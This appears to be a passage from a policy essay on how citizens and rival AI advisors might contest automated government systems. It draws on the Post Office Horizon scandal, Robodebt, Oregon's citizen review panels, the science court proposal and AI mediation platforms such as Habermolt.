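A common reply is that courts can restore the consensus by appointing an expert or by hearing the rival experts together. Kovera describes the second method, which some Australian and Canadian courts use. The experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. The judge tells the court what they agree on. The experts then testify together about the rest. They question each other first, and then the judge and the lawyers question them. Any remaining disagreement should be real, since the experts have already dropped the points on which only their clients differed.

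This ought to make jurors less likely to assume that experts who disagree have no common ground, because the jury hears about the common ground first. Kovera's laboratory collected data for three experiments on whether joint testimony makes experts less biased towards the side that hired them, whether it improves jurors' decisions and whether it changes which experts lawyers hire. Her account gives no results because the analysis was still under way.

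A neutral source doesn't necessarily help jurors tell good evidence from bad. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the warning about eyewitness mistakes that New Jersey judges read to juries. They showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial in which the identification of the suspect was either strong or weak. The odds of a conviction were about 2.5 times higher with a standard instruction than with the New Jersey one, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.9. The warning made jurors doubt the strong identification as well as the weak one.

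That warning was general, however, and a court-appointed expert could examine the evidence in the case itself and tell the panel that the audit is sound and that one of the agency's objections is mistaken. But the panel would then depend heavily on one person or system, and on whoever chose it. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, which an outsider would find very hard to detect. If the government appointed an expert from among the people who design its software, the panel might hear a consensus that exists only within that group.

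AI advisors could write a joint report in minutes, but if two copies of one model missed the same error, they would list the point as agreed. If neither saw anything wrong with the averaging, for example, the hearing would never discuss it. The organisers could reduce this risk by letting claimants such as Dana challenge any item on the agreed list before the hearing.

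## Court cases and inquiries over automated systems

In real disputes over automated systems, outsiders have often lost before rival experts could present both sides, because someone else held the evidence that would have helped them. The table introduces four such disputes.

| Case | Who held the records | How long the truth took | What turned the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system | Fujitsu, the supplier | 19 years, from 2000 to 2019 | A group lawsuit in which both sides' experts read the error records |
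| Robodebt, Australia's welfare debt scheme | Government departments | 4 years to a court order, 8 to the internal documents | A test case, then an inquiry that could demand documents |
| Houston's teacher scores | SAS, the supplier | No court ever decided whether the scores were right | A ruling that teachers had no way to check them |
| Arkansas's home-care algorithm | The state and its suppliers | About 2 years, from 2016 to 2018 | Lawsuits by legal aid lawyers |

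### Convictions on a computer's figures

The British Post Office installed Horizon in its branches in 2000 and required the subpostmasters who ran them to use it. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal explained that Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a wrong figure, and that the Post Office treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt even when they rang the helpline. Some subpostmasters falsified their accounts to hide a shortfall they couldn't pay, which was a crime.

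The Post Office itself prosecuted subpostmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting. The appeal concerned 42 people convicted between 2003 and 2013. Some had pleaded guilty, so no jury heard arguments about the software in their cases.

Fujitsu held records that could have helped the defendants. It kept an audit store, which logged every key that a subpostmaster or assistant pressed, and a Known Error Log, which its engineers used to look up faults. It also kept a report on each problem that reached the engineers. The Post Office had a contractual right to all of these records. As far as the Court of Appeal could tell, none of the 42 defendants received any of the error records.

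As prosecutor, the Post Office had a duty to investigate and to hand over anything that might undermine its case. According to the Court of Appeal's summary of *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), it instead treated every shortfall as a certain loss, in effect making the accused prove that no money was missing. Shin's model would put the burden of proof on the better-informed side, but the Post Office put it on the accused. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

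Each conviction made the next one easier, because it seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable. In August 2010, Post Office manager Rod Ismay cited the record of prosecutions in an internal report defending the system.

Ismay also considered an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt prosecutions and raise questions about people already in prison. The Post Office did not appoint independent reviewers until July 2012. Economic models of disclosure usually deal with when a party will reveal a report it already has. Ismay's warning suggests that a duty to disclose can also discourage an institution from investigating in the first place.

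### The fight for the error log

Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, was among the first to object. According to the trade magazine Computer Weekly, he asked for access to check the data behind his figures and got no reply, though a manager wrote off his loss in 2002. Like the other subpostmasters, he could see only his own branch's records. The Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office was strongly reluctant to do anything that might alert other subpostmasters to Horizon's problems. Subpostmasters formed an action group in 2009, after Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them.

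In 2017, the High Court combined the claims of more than 500 subpostmasters. The Post Office spent over £100 million of public money resisting the claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. At an early hearing, the claimants asked for the Known Error Log. The Post Office's barrister replied that the log belonged to Fujitsu and was irrelevant. He gave the example of a printer that works if you kick it on the left-hand side.

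In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the trial judge, Fraser (2019), found both objections wrong. The contract entitled the Post Office to Fujitsu's records for court cases and provided for access by the other side's experts. The log contained many faults that could affect branch accounts. The Post Office had been repeating what Fujitsu told it, so an AI advisor working for the Post Office might have given a panel the same false account without knowing it was false.

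The technical experts gained access to the log only because the Post Office's barrister suggested letting them inspect it. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, read it at Fujitsu's premises and found references to engineers' reports on individual problems, which the claimants then requested. More than 218,000 of the engineers' reports arrived two weeks before the experts' own reports were due, and others followed during the trial. In autumn 2019, months after the trial ended, the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 more log entries, which Fujitsu had said it no longer had. Fraser decided the case without these entries because he thought reopening the trial would delay everyone too long.

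### Rare bugs and false accusations

The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, started from Horizon's overall reliability, while the other expert, Coyne, started from individual faults that Fujitsu's staff had recorded. The Post Office's barrister suggested to Coyne that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a bug.

Even rare bugs can explain many of the accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts twelve times a year, and Horizon wrongly reports a shortfall once in 10,000 balances. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 24, a third of the shortfalls are false, even though Horizon is right in 99.99% of balances. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any system that makes many decisions and few mistakes. The useful question is how often the software is at fault when people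 deny owing the money.

Fraser rejected the lightning comparison because the engineers' reports showed faults that could have affected branch accounts a great many times. One engineer wrote in February 2006 that a problem had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. Worden accepted in his written evidence that Horizon had 11 bugs, and by the end of the trial, the Post Office could no longer deny that the system had many.

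Checking a single record would have settled some disputes. In October 2012, the Post Office's management data recorded that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He denied it but paid the money, and brought in a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. When a Fujitsu engineer checked the audit store, its records confirmed that he was right. The Post Office didn't routinely consult this store in disputes. Fujitsu charged for requests above a yearly allowance, and some internal documents suggested that the cost put people off asking. Mr Justice Fraser saw no sensible reason for failing to check it.

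People who had worked on the system also helped. Evidence from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, led the court to find that Fujitsu could remotely change a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing, which nobody could have learned from one branch's papers.

In December 2019, Fraser ruled that the original Horizon was not robust and that the 2010 version was questionable, although the experts agreed that the version then in use was far better. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions hadn't depended on Horizon's reliability. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Independent reported that the public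 inquiry, in its first volume, considered it a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

### Robodebt

The averaging in Dana's case resembles a real Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with yearly totals from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't produce payslips or bank statements, officials spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and billed the person for the difference. Software took over most of this work in 2016.

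Unlike Horizon's bugs, the averaging was never much of a secret. Anyone with irregular work could compare their payslips with the letter, and journalists explained the method within months of the automation. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only one person while the agency kept billing others.

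In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid went to the Federal Court to challenge the use of averaged income to establish welfare debts. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato's case was harder to end this way because the government had seized her tax refund and she was claiming interest on it. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone was not enough to establish a debt. On 27 November, the court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent. In 2020, the government promised to refund about A$721 million.

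The court order settled the legal question but didn't establish who in government had known the scheme was unlawful. A class action might have revealed this, but the parties settled in November 2020 with no admission of liability. When Justice Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people. He didn't think the evidence before him showed that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

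The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, could compel documents and question ministers in public. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The Commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. After this evidence came out, lawyers for the class action returned to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

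A citizen panel with two advisors would probably have found the flaw in the averaging as quickly as Carney did. It would have had little chance of finding the 2014 advice, because the advice was private, and the adversarial procedure in Block and Parker's laboratory failed with that kind of information. But Robodebt continued for more than two years after Carney's first ruling mainly because the ruling didn't bind the government in anyone else's case. A panel would have the same limitation if it could cancel Dana's bill but not stop the agency from sending others.

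### Teachers' scores and hours of care

The Houston school district used an algorithm from the software company SAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. Teachers and their union sued in 2014. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, and even the teachers' expert, who saw more of it than any teacher could, couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also wouldn't promptly correct one teacher's score, because that meant recalculating everyone else's.

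In May 2017, a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on one claim, that the district was denying them a fair chance to challenge their scores. He didn't order SAS to reveal its program. If the teachers won, the remedy would be to stop the district from using secret scores to dismiss people. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, so the case ended without establishing whether the scores were accurate.

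In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. A nurse asked each person a long list of questions, and the software used some of the answers to calculate the hours. Many people lost hours, and the nurses couldn't say why. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that lawsuits by Legal Aid of Arkansas uncovered two errors. A supplier had used a version that didn't properly account for diabetes, and another error gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

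In 2018, a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because officials hadn't given the public proper notice of it. The programming errors mattered to patients, but the ruling didn't depend on them.

### Why challengers rarely get to test the system

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes in which affected people, campaigners, workers or regulators challenged an AI system. They found six ways in which institutions commonly respond:

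- denying responsibility
- denying or playing down the harm
- restricting people's ability to challenge the system
- defending the algorithm
- avoiding scrutiny
- delaying or making strategic concessions

The Post Office did most of these. Pi and colleagues found that success is often partial or reversible, and depends partly on whether people can trace the harm to the system and whether an alternative is available. They chose well-documented, prominent cases, so their study can't show how often challenges succeed in general. People who gave up early, as many subpostmasters must have done, rarely leave a public record.

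They advise challengers to argue about procedural rights and not only technical faults. The Houston and Arkansas cases support this advice, since the teachers and patients didn't have to prove that the algorithm was wrong. But a procedural victory can leave the public knowing no more about the system than before, so the best argument a rival advisor can make for Dana may not teach the panel how the software works.

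American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, face similar obstacles in criminal cases. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* draws on interviews with 17 people from this community about software such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. Testing such software involves more than reading its code. When a DNA sample mixes several people's genetic material, for example, a defender also needs to know how many contributors the laboratory analyst entered and which two explanations the analyst had the program compare.

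Several defenders said that when a judge finally allowed them to examine a tool, the prosecutors or the supplier withdrew the evidence. That may have helped the defendant, but nobody found out whether the tool worked, and other prosecutors could go on using it. The defenders also said that judges and jurors accepted the software too readily, and that experts were hard to find and pay for. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* cites a report that public defenders in New Orleans until recently had so many minor cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client. The interviews didn't include prosecutors or suppliers, who might explain the withdrawals differently.

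### Rights to an explanation

European law now gives people some access to information about automated decisions without a lawsuit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people contest certain decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. It also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right means in the case of an Austrian woman. A phone company had refused her a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check.

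The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might help. If the credit company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. This put her in a better position than the Houston teachers, because the company couldn't decide for itself what stayed secret.

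Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024) adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right can cover cases where an official made the final choice. But the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, so it doesn't cover an ordinary accounting program like Horizon, and it probably doesn't cover a program that only divides yearly pay by twelve.

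These rights mostly help people understand their own cases. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* distinguishes between contesting a result, the reasoning behind it and the whole system. A loan applicant can contest a refusal without any explanation. To contest the reasoning, she needs to know, for example, that the bank counted her career break against her, and to contest the system, she needs to know how it treats all applicants.

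Under the Austrian ruling, Dana could find out that the software averaged her pay, which would be enough to overturn her bill. The ruling wouldn't entitle her to the agency's audits, its list of known errors or other claimants' bills. A panel asking whether the software correctly identifies overpayments would need all three. Legal rights of this kind would have helped Robodebt claimants much more than they would have helped subpostmasters.

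In English civil cases, a party must disclose relevant documents that it has a right to inspect, even if its supplier keeps them, so Fraser could treat the Known Error Log as the Post Office's responsibility. Subpostmasters accused of crimes already had a right to evidence that undermined the prosecution, but they couldn't enforce it without knowing that the records existed.

### What a cheap AI advocate would change

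A cheap AI advocate could take over much of the reading. At two minutes each, a person would need about 900 eight-hour days to read the 218,000 engineers' reports that Fujitsu produced, but the claimants had two weeks. An AI system could read them all in that time and might notice more. Worden selected 259 entries from the Known Error Log by searching for the pound sign, but engineers sometimes wrote "pds" or left out the currency. A language model could recognise a missing sum either way.

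An AI advisor would also help people who can't afford lawyers begin to challenge automated decisions. It could have explained to a Robodebt claimant in minutes why the income averaging was wrong and drafted an appeal. If many subpostmasters had used the same advisor from 2000 and agreed to let it compare their accounts, it might have detected similar unexplained shortfalls years before they found one another.

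The effect on lawyers' bills is less certain. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that legal costs and payments to litigation funders significantly reduced what subpostmasters received from their settlement. Cheaper advocates would leave claimants with more of the money. But an institution could use the same technology to produce more objections and more documents, and the Post Office had already disclosed about 518,000 documents, while the claimants had disclosed 1,525.

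The public defenders relied on experts to know what to ask for. On the first day, an AI advisor could request the error logs and release notes that large computer systems usually have. It could also press for a precise answer if an institution claimed that the records were irrelevant. But courts generally expect an expert witness to be a person who can answer questions under oath, so someone would still have to check the AI's analysis and defend it.

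AI advisors can't uncover evidence that is missing from the documents people give them. No advisor could have discovered Fujitsu's remote access from a subpostmaster's receipts, or found the 2014 advice on Robodebt from a claimant's payslips. In both cases, outsiders needed a court or commission with the power to demand evidence.

Standing, the right to bring a case, would also remain a problem. Courts usually require a harm they can still put right, which is why cancelling Masterton's debt was enough to end her case. AI could help find a hundred more claimants, but an agency could still avoid a ruling by cancelling each debt as soon as the debtor sued. A panel could get around this problem if it had the power to examine the system itself, whether or not Dana's bill was still in dispute.

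Settlements present the same difficulty, because an agency can pay the claimant and keep the facts private. The subpostmasters and the Post Office settled shortly before Fraser published his judgment, after he had heard the evidence and circulated a draft. The Criminal Cases Review Commission relied on his findings about Horizon's bugs when it sent the 42 convictions back to the Court of Appeal, and those findings would not exist if the parties had settled before the trial. A cheap advocate might make such settlements more common, if a stronger case persuaded the institution to pay sooner. For the benefits panel, one remedy would be to publish the advisors' technical findings and the documents behind them even when the agency withdraws the bill.

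## Citizens judging rival advocates outside court

Some public bodies already ask ordinary citizens to hear opposing sides and form a view. The example closest to the benefits panel is in the US state of Oregon, where small groups of voters question advocates for and against a proposed law and then write a page about it for everyone else. Researchers have tested what people learn from that page, whereas most experiments with AI debaters recorded only which answer people picked. But a proposed law has no agreed correct answer, so nobody can check whether the panel was right.

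### Oregon's panels

Oregon's citizens can put a proposed law to a statewide vote by collecting enough signatures. The Citizens' Initiative Review examines some of these measures before the vote. The legislature authorised it as a trial in 2009 and set up a permanent commission to run it in 2011. Under the rules given in Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, each panel has 18 to 24 voters who roughly match the electorate in location, party, age and how often they vote. They receive the state's average wage and their travel costs. They meet for three to five days, and the measure's supporters and opponents get equal time unless most of the panel decides otherwise.

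The panel also questions independent experts and talks in small groups. It then writes a statement with its main factual findings and the arguments for and against the measure. The advocates may comment on the draft arguments, but the panel decides the final wording. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

The first two panels met in August 2010. One considered Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and jail for repeated drunk driving. A retired district attorney argued for it, and two representatives of the state's criminal defence lawyers argued against it. The other considered Measure 74, which would have licensed suppliers of medical marijuana. Its authors argued for it, and a sheriff and a district attorney argued against it.

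*CIR Statements 2010 2018* (Citizens' Initiative Review, 2021) records that the panels voted 21 to 3 against the sentencing measure and 13 to 11 for the marijuana measure. But voters passed the sentencing measure with 56.9% in favor and rejected the marijuana measure with 55.8% voting against, according to *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2021).

One reason is that most voters didn't read the panels' pages or even know about them. Gastil and Knobloch found that those who did read them became much less inclined to support either measure. On marijuana, this moved readers away from the panel's majority. They may have paid more attention to the findings than to the vote, since 23 of the 24 panelists had agreed that the measure was unclear about regulation and enforcement. If so, readers used the page as a source of information and not just as voting advice.

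The sentencing panel's page also shows how hard it is for citizens to settle a disputed fact. It lists as a key finding that minimum sentences had not proven to be a significant deterrent. Twenty-one panelists agreed with the finding, and the same number opposed the measure. The three supporters wrote that statistics show such sentences reduce violent crime. The majority wrote that the measure would cost $238 million over ten years, while the minority put the cost at a fifth of one percent of the state's general fund. Both figures may be accurate, but a voter who read only the first would get a very different impression from one who read only the second.

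### What voters learned from the statements

The best evidence comes from *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), which pooled survey experiments on thirteen reviews in Oregon and four other states. In the month before each election, some voters received the panel's statement, while others received either the official voter guide or nothing. All of them then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true or false. The experiments covered 10,872 voters and 82 claims, and answers were scored from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one.

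Readers scored better on twelve of the thirteen measures, but the average gain was only 0.18 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen reader would outscore a randomly chosen non-reader about 55% of the time.

| What the comparison group read | Comparison group's correct answers | Correct answers with the panel's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing or the official guide (all thirteen reviews) | 44% | about 54% |
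| The official guide, against the panel's statement alone | 44% | 50% |
| The official guide, against the guide plus the panel's statement | 49% | about 60% |

The 54% in the first row comes from the reported gain of about 10 points. Gastil and colleagues also give a figure of about 60%, which doesn't fit that gain. The share of wrong answers fell by 8 points, from roughly 30% to 22%.

The effect varied a lot between claims. Of the 69 claims with enough answers to analyze separately, the statement clearly improved answers on 21 and made no clear difference on 48, after correction for multiple tests. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally, which is encouraging for a subject like benefits, where people already have strong loyalties.

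Rivals write part of Oregon's official guide. The Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020) describes a committee that drafts a neutral explanation of up to 500 words. It has two supporters, two opponents and a fifth member whom the other four choose. Perhaps voters learn less from a text that opponents negotiate among themselves than from one by lay people who have questioned them. The experiment's comparison with the official guide is only weak evidence for this, since it also covered states where officials write the guide.

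There are conflicting reports on the first review. Gastil and Knobloch's evaluation found that readers became more knowledgeable about both 2010 measures. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment in which one of the 2010 statements affected what voters knew and how they meant to vote, and a phone survey with mixed results. Yet in the pooled analysis, the sentencing review was the only one that produced no gain. That analysis counts confidence as well as correctness, which may explain some of the difference.

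Each person took one survey, so these experiments can't show how long the knowledge lasts. They also showed the statement to people who had agreed to take a survey, whereas a voter at home with a thick pamphlet may never reach the right page. Gastil and colleagues estimated that over 40% of Oregon voters seek out the statement. Gastil was also among the first to propose such panels, in a 2000 book, though he designed the studies to test whether they work.

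No experiment isolated the effect of the advocates, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for rival advisors. The voters who learned something had read one page written by panelists who had spent days with advocates, experts and each other. Nobody ran a second panel that heard only the neutral experts and compared the two pages. The advocates may have drawn out facts that the experts would have missed, or the panel may have learned mostly from the experts and spent its time with the advocates sorting out exaggerations.

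The benefits panel could still copy the last step. Only its fifteen members would come to understand the software, but a page of their findings could be sent to the public with every bill. Dana's neighbour, who has a steady wage, would learn that the calculation is right for him, and the roofer would learn that it is probably wrong for him.

Oregon's commission depends on charitable foundations and individual donors, and it held no statewide review in 2018 or 2020 because it lacked funds. A panel on an automated agency would need a budget that neither the agency nor its critics could cut. Shumway (2026) reported in *Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals* that no citizens' measure collected enough valid signatures for the November 2026 ballot, so the Oregon commission will have none to examine.

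### Deliberative polls and who turns up

The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which measures learning and opinion among its participants. Researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting, usually over a weekend. The participants get balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and agree on questions for a panel of competing experts or politicians. They then answer the original survey again. The experts mostly answer participants' questions, so unlike debaters they don't control which points the audience hears.

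A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the experts from that of the briefing. One Danish study, *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*, dealt with this by questioning its participants at recruitment, after an information video, after the deliberation and a month later. Between 85 and 89 people answered. The same design would suit the benefits panel, because it would show how much the advisors add to a plain explanation of the software and how much of that remains a month later.

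Two of the Danish measures were how stable people's opinions were over time and how well they fitted together. These are reasonable signs that someone has thought a question through, but they don't show that the person is right. A panel member who firmly believed in the averaging would also give stable and consistent answers.

Critics of these events note that even when invitations are random, the people who attend are not a random sample. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how the benefits software works, and 30% know that it averages. A hundred of them accept the invitation, and because they are more interested than the rest, 50% of them already know. After the event, 70% do. Comparing that 70% with the original 30% would suggest a gain of 40 points, but the participants gained only 20.

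Comparing participants' answers with their earlier ones solves that problem but leaves two others. People may look up the answers at home after the first survey, so researchers need a control group that takes both surveys without attending. And the other 900 might have learned less from the same weekend, because they care less. Oregon's panels have this weakness too. The panelists "chose to participate", according to the published description, and balancing them by age and party doesn't make them typical in their patience for hearings. Pay helps recruit people who can't afford the time off, but not people who would hate attending however much they were paid.

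### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted scientists to settle disputed facts, such as whether a policy's side effects are real, before the public argued about the policy. He proposed this to the US Congress and then, in 1967, to readers of the journal *Science*. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had arrived at a similar scheme, tells the story in *The Science Court* (1993). Experts were contradicting each other in public about nuclear power, and the *New York Times* carried one advertisement with hundreds of scientists against it and another with hundreds in favour. Opposing experts had little reason to answer each other's points, so outsiders couldn't tell where they really disagreed.

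In a science court, experts for each side would argue before a panel of judges, who would be competent scientists from outside the disputed field. The judges might rule on whether a certain dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not on whether electricity was worth that harm. The court would make no recommendations. According to *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977), the court's findings were meant to help people who aren't scientists make informed decisions. Scientists would have much less difficulty with technical evidence than lay judges do. But the public would have to accept the findings on trust, so even a very accurate science court might leave people understanding little more than before.

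In 1976, President Ford's administration set up a task force to plan a trial run. The task force added a first stage in which the two sides would list the facts they agreed on. About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, including the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's most famous critic, who ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977, the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, Carter's science advisers had other priorities, and the trial run never took place.

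The proposal lost support partly because of its name. Kantrowitz had called it the "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but journalists preferred "science court", and critics were soon warning of a "supreme court" of science that would dictate the truth. Mazur also thinks demand faded because environmental protesters became professional lobbyists. Technical disputes looked more orderly, although he doubts that anyone was resolving them better.

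### Can facts be separated from values?

The critics' main philosophical objection was that a court can't rule on the facts of a policy dispute without bringing in values. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, replied that a court needs to remove only the blatant value judgments. Values that both sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision, can safely stay in the statements.

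Mazur had tried this on a dispute in New York State about whether high-voltage power lines endanger health. Marino and Becker, the scientists warning of a hazard, gave him a list of factual claims, which he sent to the scientists on the other side. They objected that the claims were too vague to test, but thought the list much better after Marino and Becker rewrote it. The two sides had testified at the same hearings during a three-year controversy without discussing their disagreements directly. Kantrowitz ran similar exercises at universities on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, also in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur reports that separating facts from policy was never a serious problem, and that the experts disagreed about less than anyone had expected.

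This is good evidence that opponents can agree on how to word a factual question. But supporters of the idea ran all these exercises, and Marino and Becker took part in the trial that they and Mazur defend in their chapter. It is harder to settle what judges should do when the evidence is incomplete. If a study suggests a 60% chance that the leaked chemicals made people ill, someone has to decide whether that is enough to find that they did. A person who worries most about sick neighbours will want a lower threshold than one who worries most about ruining a company without cause. Rewording the question doesn't remove that choice, though a court could avoid some of the trouble by publishing the 60% instead of a verdict.

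Mazur found that existing knowledge could never settle the disagreements that remained at the end, usually because nobody had suitable data. He concluded that the judges were unnecessary, since they could only rule that nobody knew. A referee could instead help the two sides list the facts they agreed on and the facts they disputed. In the benefits dispute, however, the agency's files contain the answers to many of the questions, so the lists would be a good start but judges would still have something to decide.

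Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. A benefits agency that is successfully collecting money has little to gain from a hearing about its software, so a voluntary scheme would probably attract only claimants. Mazur had the impression that audiences at the university trials found them educational, but he reports no test of what they learned.

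### AI mediators

Most of the recent projects that bring AI into public deliberation use it to reduce conflict between people. An AI mediator reads group members' opinions and drafts a statement they can all accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine. *Habermolt* recounts that it did better than human mediators in a large British study.

In one system, each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticize it, and the system produces a new draft. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

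In Dana's case, a mediator would succeed by finding a statement the panel could agree on, such as that the software is mostly right but the agency should take more care with irregular earners. All fifteen panelists might endorse that statement, and Dana would still owe 2,400 pounds. A claimants' advisor would have every reason to attack it. The British study measured agreement, and people can agree on something false. After the round of criticism, the system also gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. That would help a lone panelist with a groundless theory as much as one who had spotted the averaging.

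*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which aims to help people accept decisions that go against them. An AI interviewer spends 45 minutes asking people about their lives and their views on topics such as the minimum wage. The system predicts their positions on a proposal and shows them on a chart, where users can click on other people and hear recordings of their experiences. In an experiment with 181 online workers, every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the chart reported more trust, thought the decisions more legitimate and felt that they understood other people better. They didn't consistently become more curious about others or more willing to talk to them.

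These are self-reports about understanding other people, and the experiment didn't test knowledge of any institution. The result is also slightly worrying for an agency's critics. If hearing other people's stories makes a decision seem fairer whatever its merits, an agency could use such a system to get claimants to accept bills they don't owe.

AI can also help run deliberations between people who would otherwise never meet. The introduction to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes Stanford University's AI-assisted platform, which has hosted discussions in several languages, including one for Meta. Alice Siu, who helps direct the Stanford laboratory behind the platform, reports shifts in opinion and greater trust in democratic processes. A shift in opinion shows that the event had an effect, but a separate test is needed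 to tell whether people learned something or were merely persuaded.

### AI representatives

An AI representative speaks for one person. On the Habermolt platform, each user's agent interviews the user and keeps notes. It can join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose group statements and rank everyone else's. The agents elect the winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them. By the time of the 2026 report, the platform had held 140 deliberations with 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions.

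An agent that represents a user does its job if it reports that user's view faithfully, even when the view is mistaken. For example, a representative for Dana that knew only her notes might report that she thinks a clerk mistyped her pay. In rival advice, by contrast, advisors are assigned sides and an outside judge picks a winner.

The agents didn't always report their users' views distinctly, either. *Habermolt* measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same in content. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the user didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison with interviews is rough, because only 33 opinions came from them and people who sit through an interview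 may differ from those who don't. But it suggests that when an agent knows little about its user's view, it substitutes the model's own.

The researchers also compared ten ways of combining opinions into one statement. No method was best at both reflecting what the agents thought and giving a policymaker something to act on. AI judges scored the methods on only ten discussions.

Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, who contributed an essay to the Centre's collection, object to simulated participation on principle. They argue that good policy can't make up for leaving people out of the decisions that shape it, and that democracy should build people's capacity to take part. Habermolt is a milder case than a simulation built from data that people never agreed to share, because its users give their own views and can correct their agents. But a user who lets the agent handle everything learns nothing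 about the subject, however good the result.

Representatives might still give rival advisors useful evidence. A claimants' advisor needs to know how thousands of people actually earned their money, and AI agents could collect that information quickly, but they would have to ask claimants directly. Short interviews with a hundred claimants would record which months each of them worked. If the agents wrote from old notes instead, they might send the panel a hundred versions of the model's own position on averaging.
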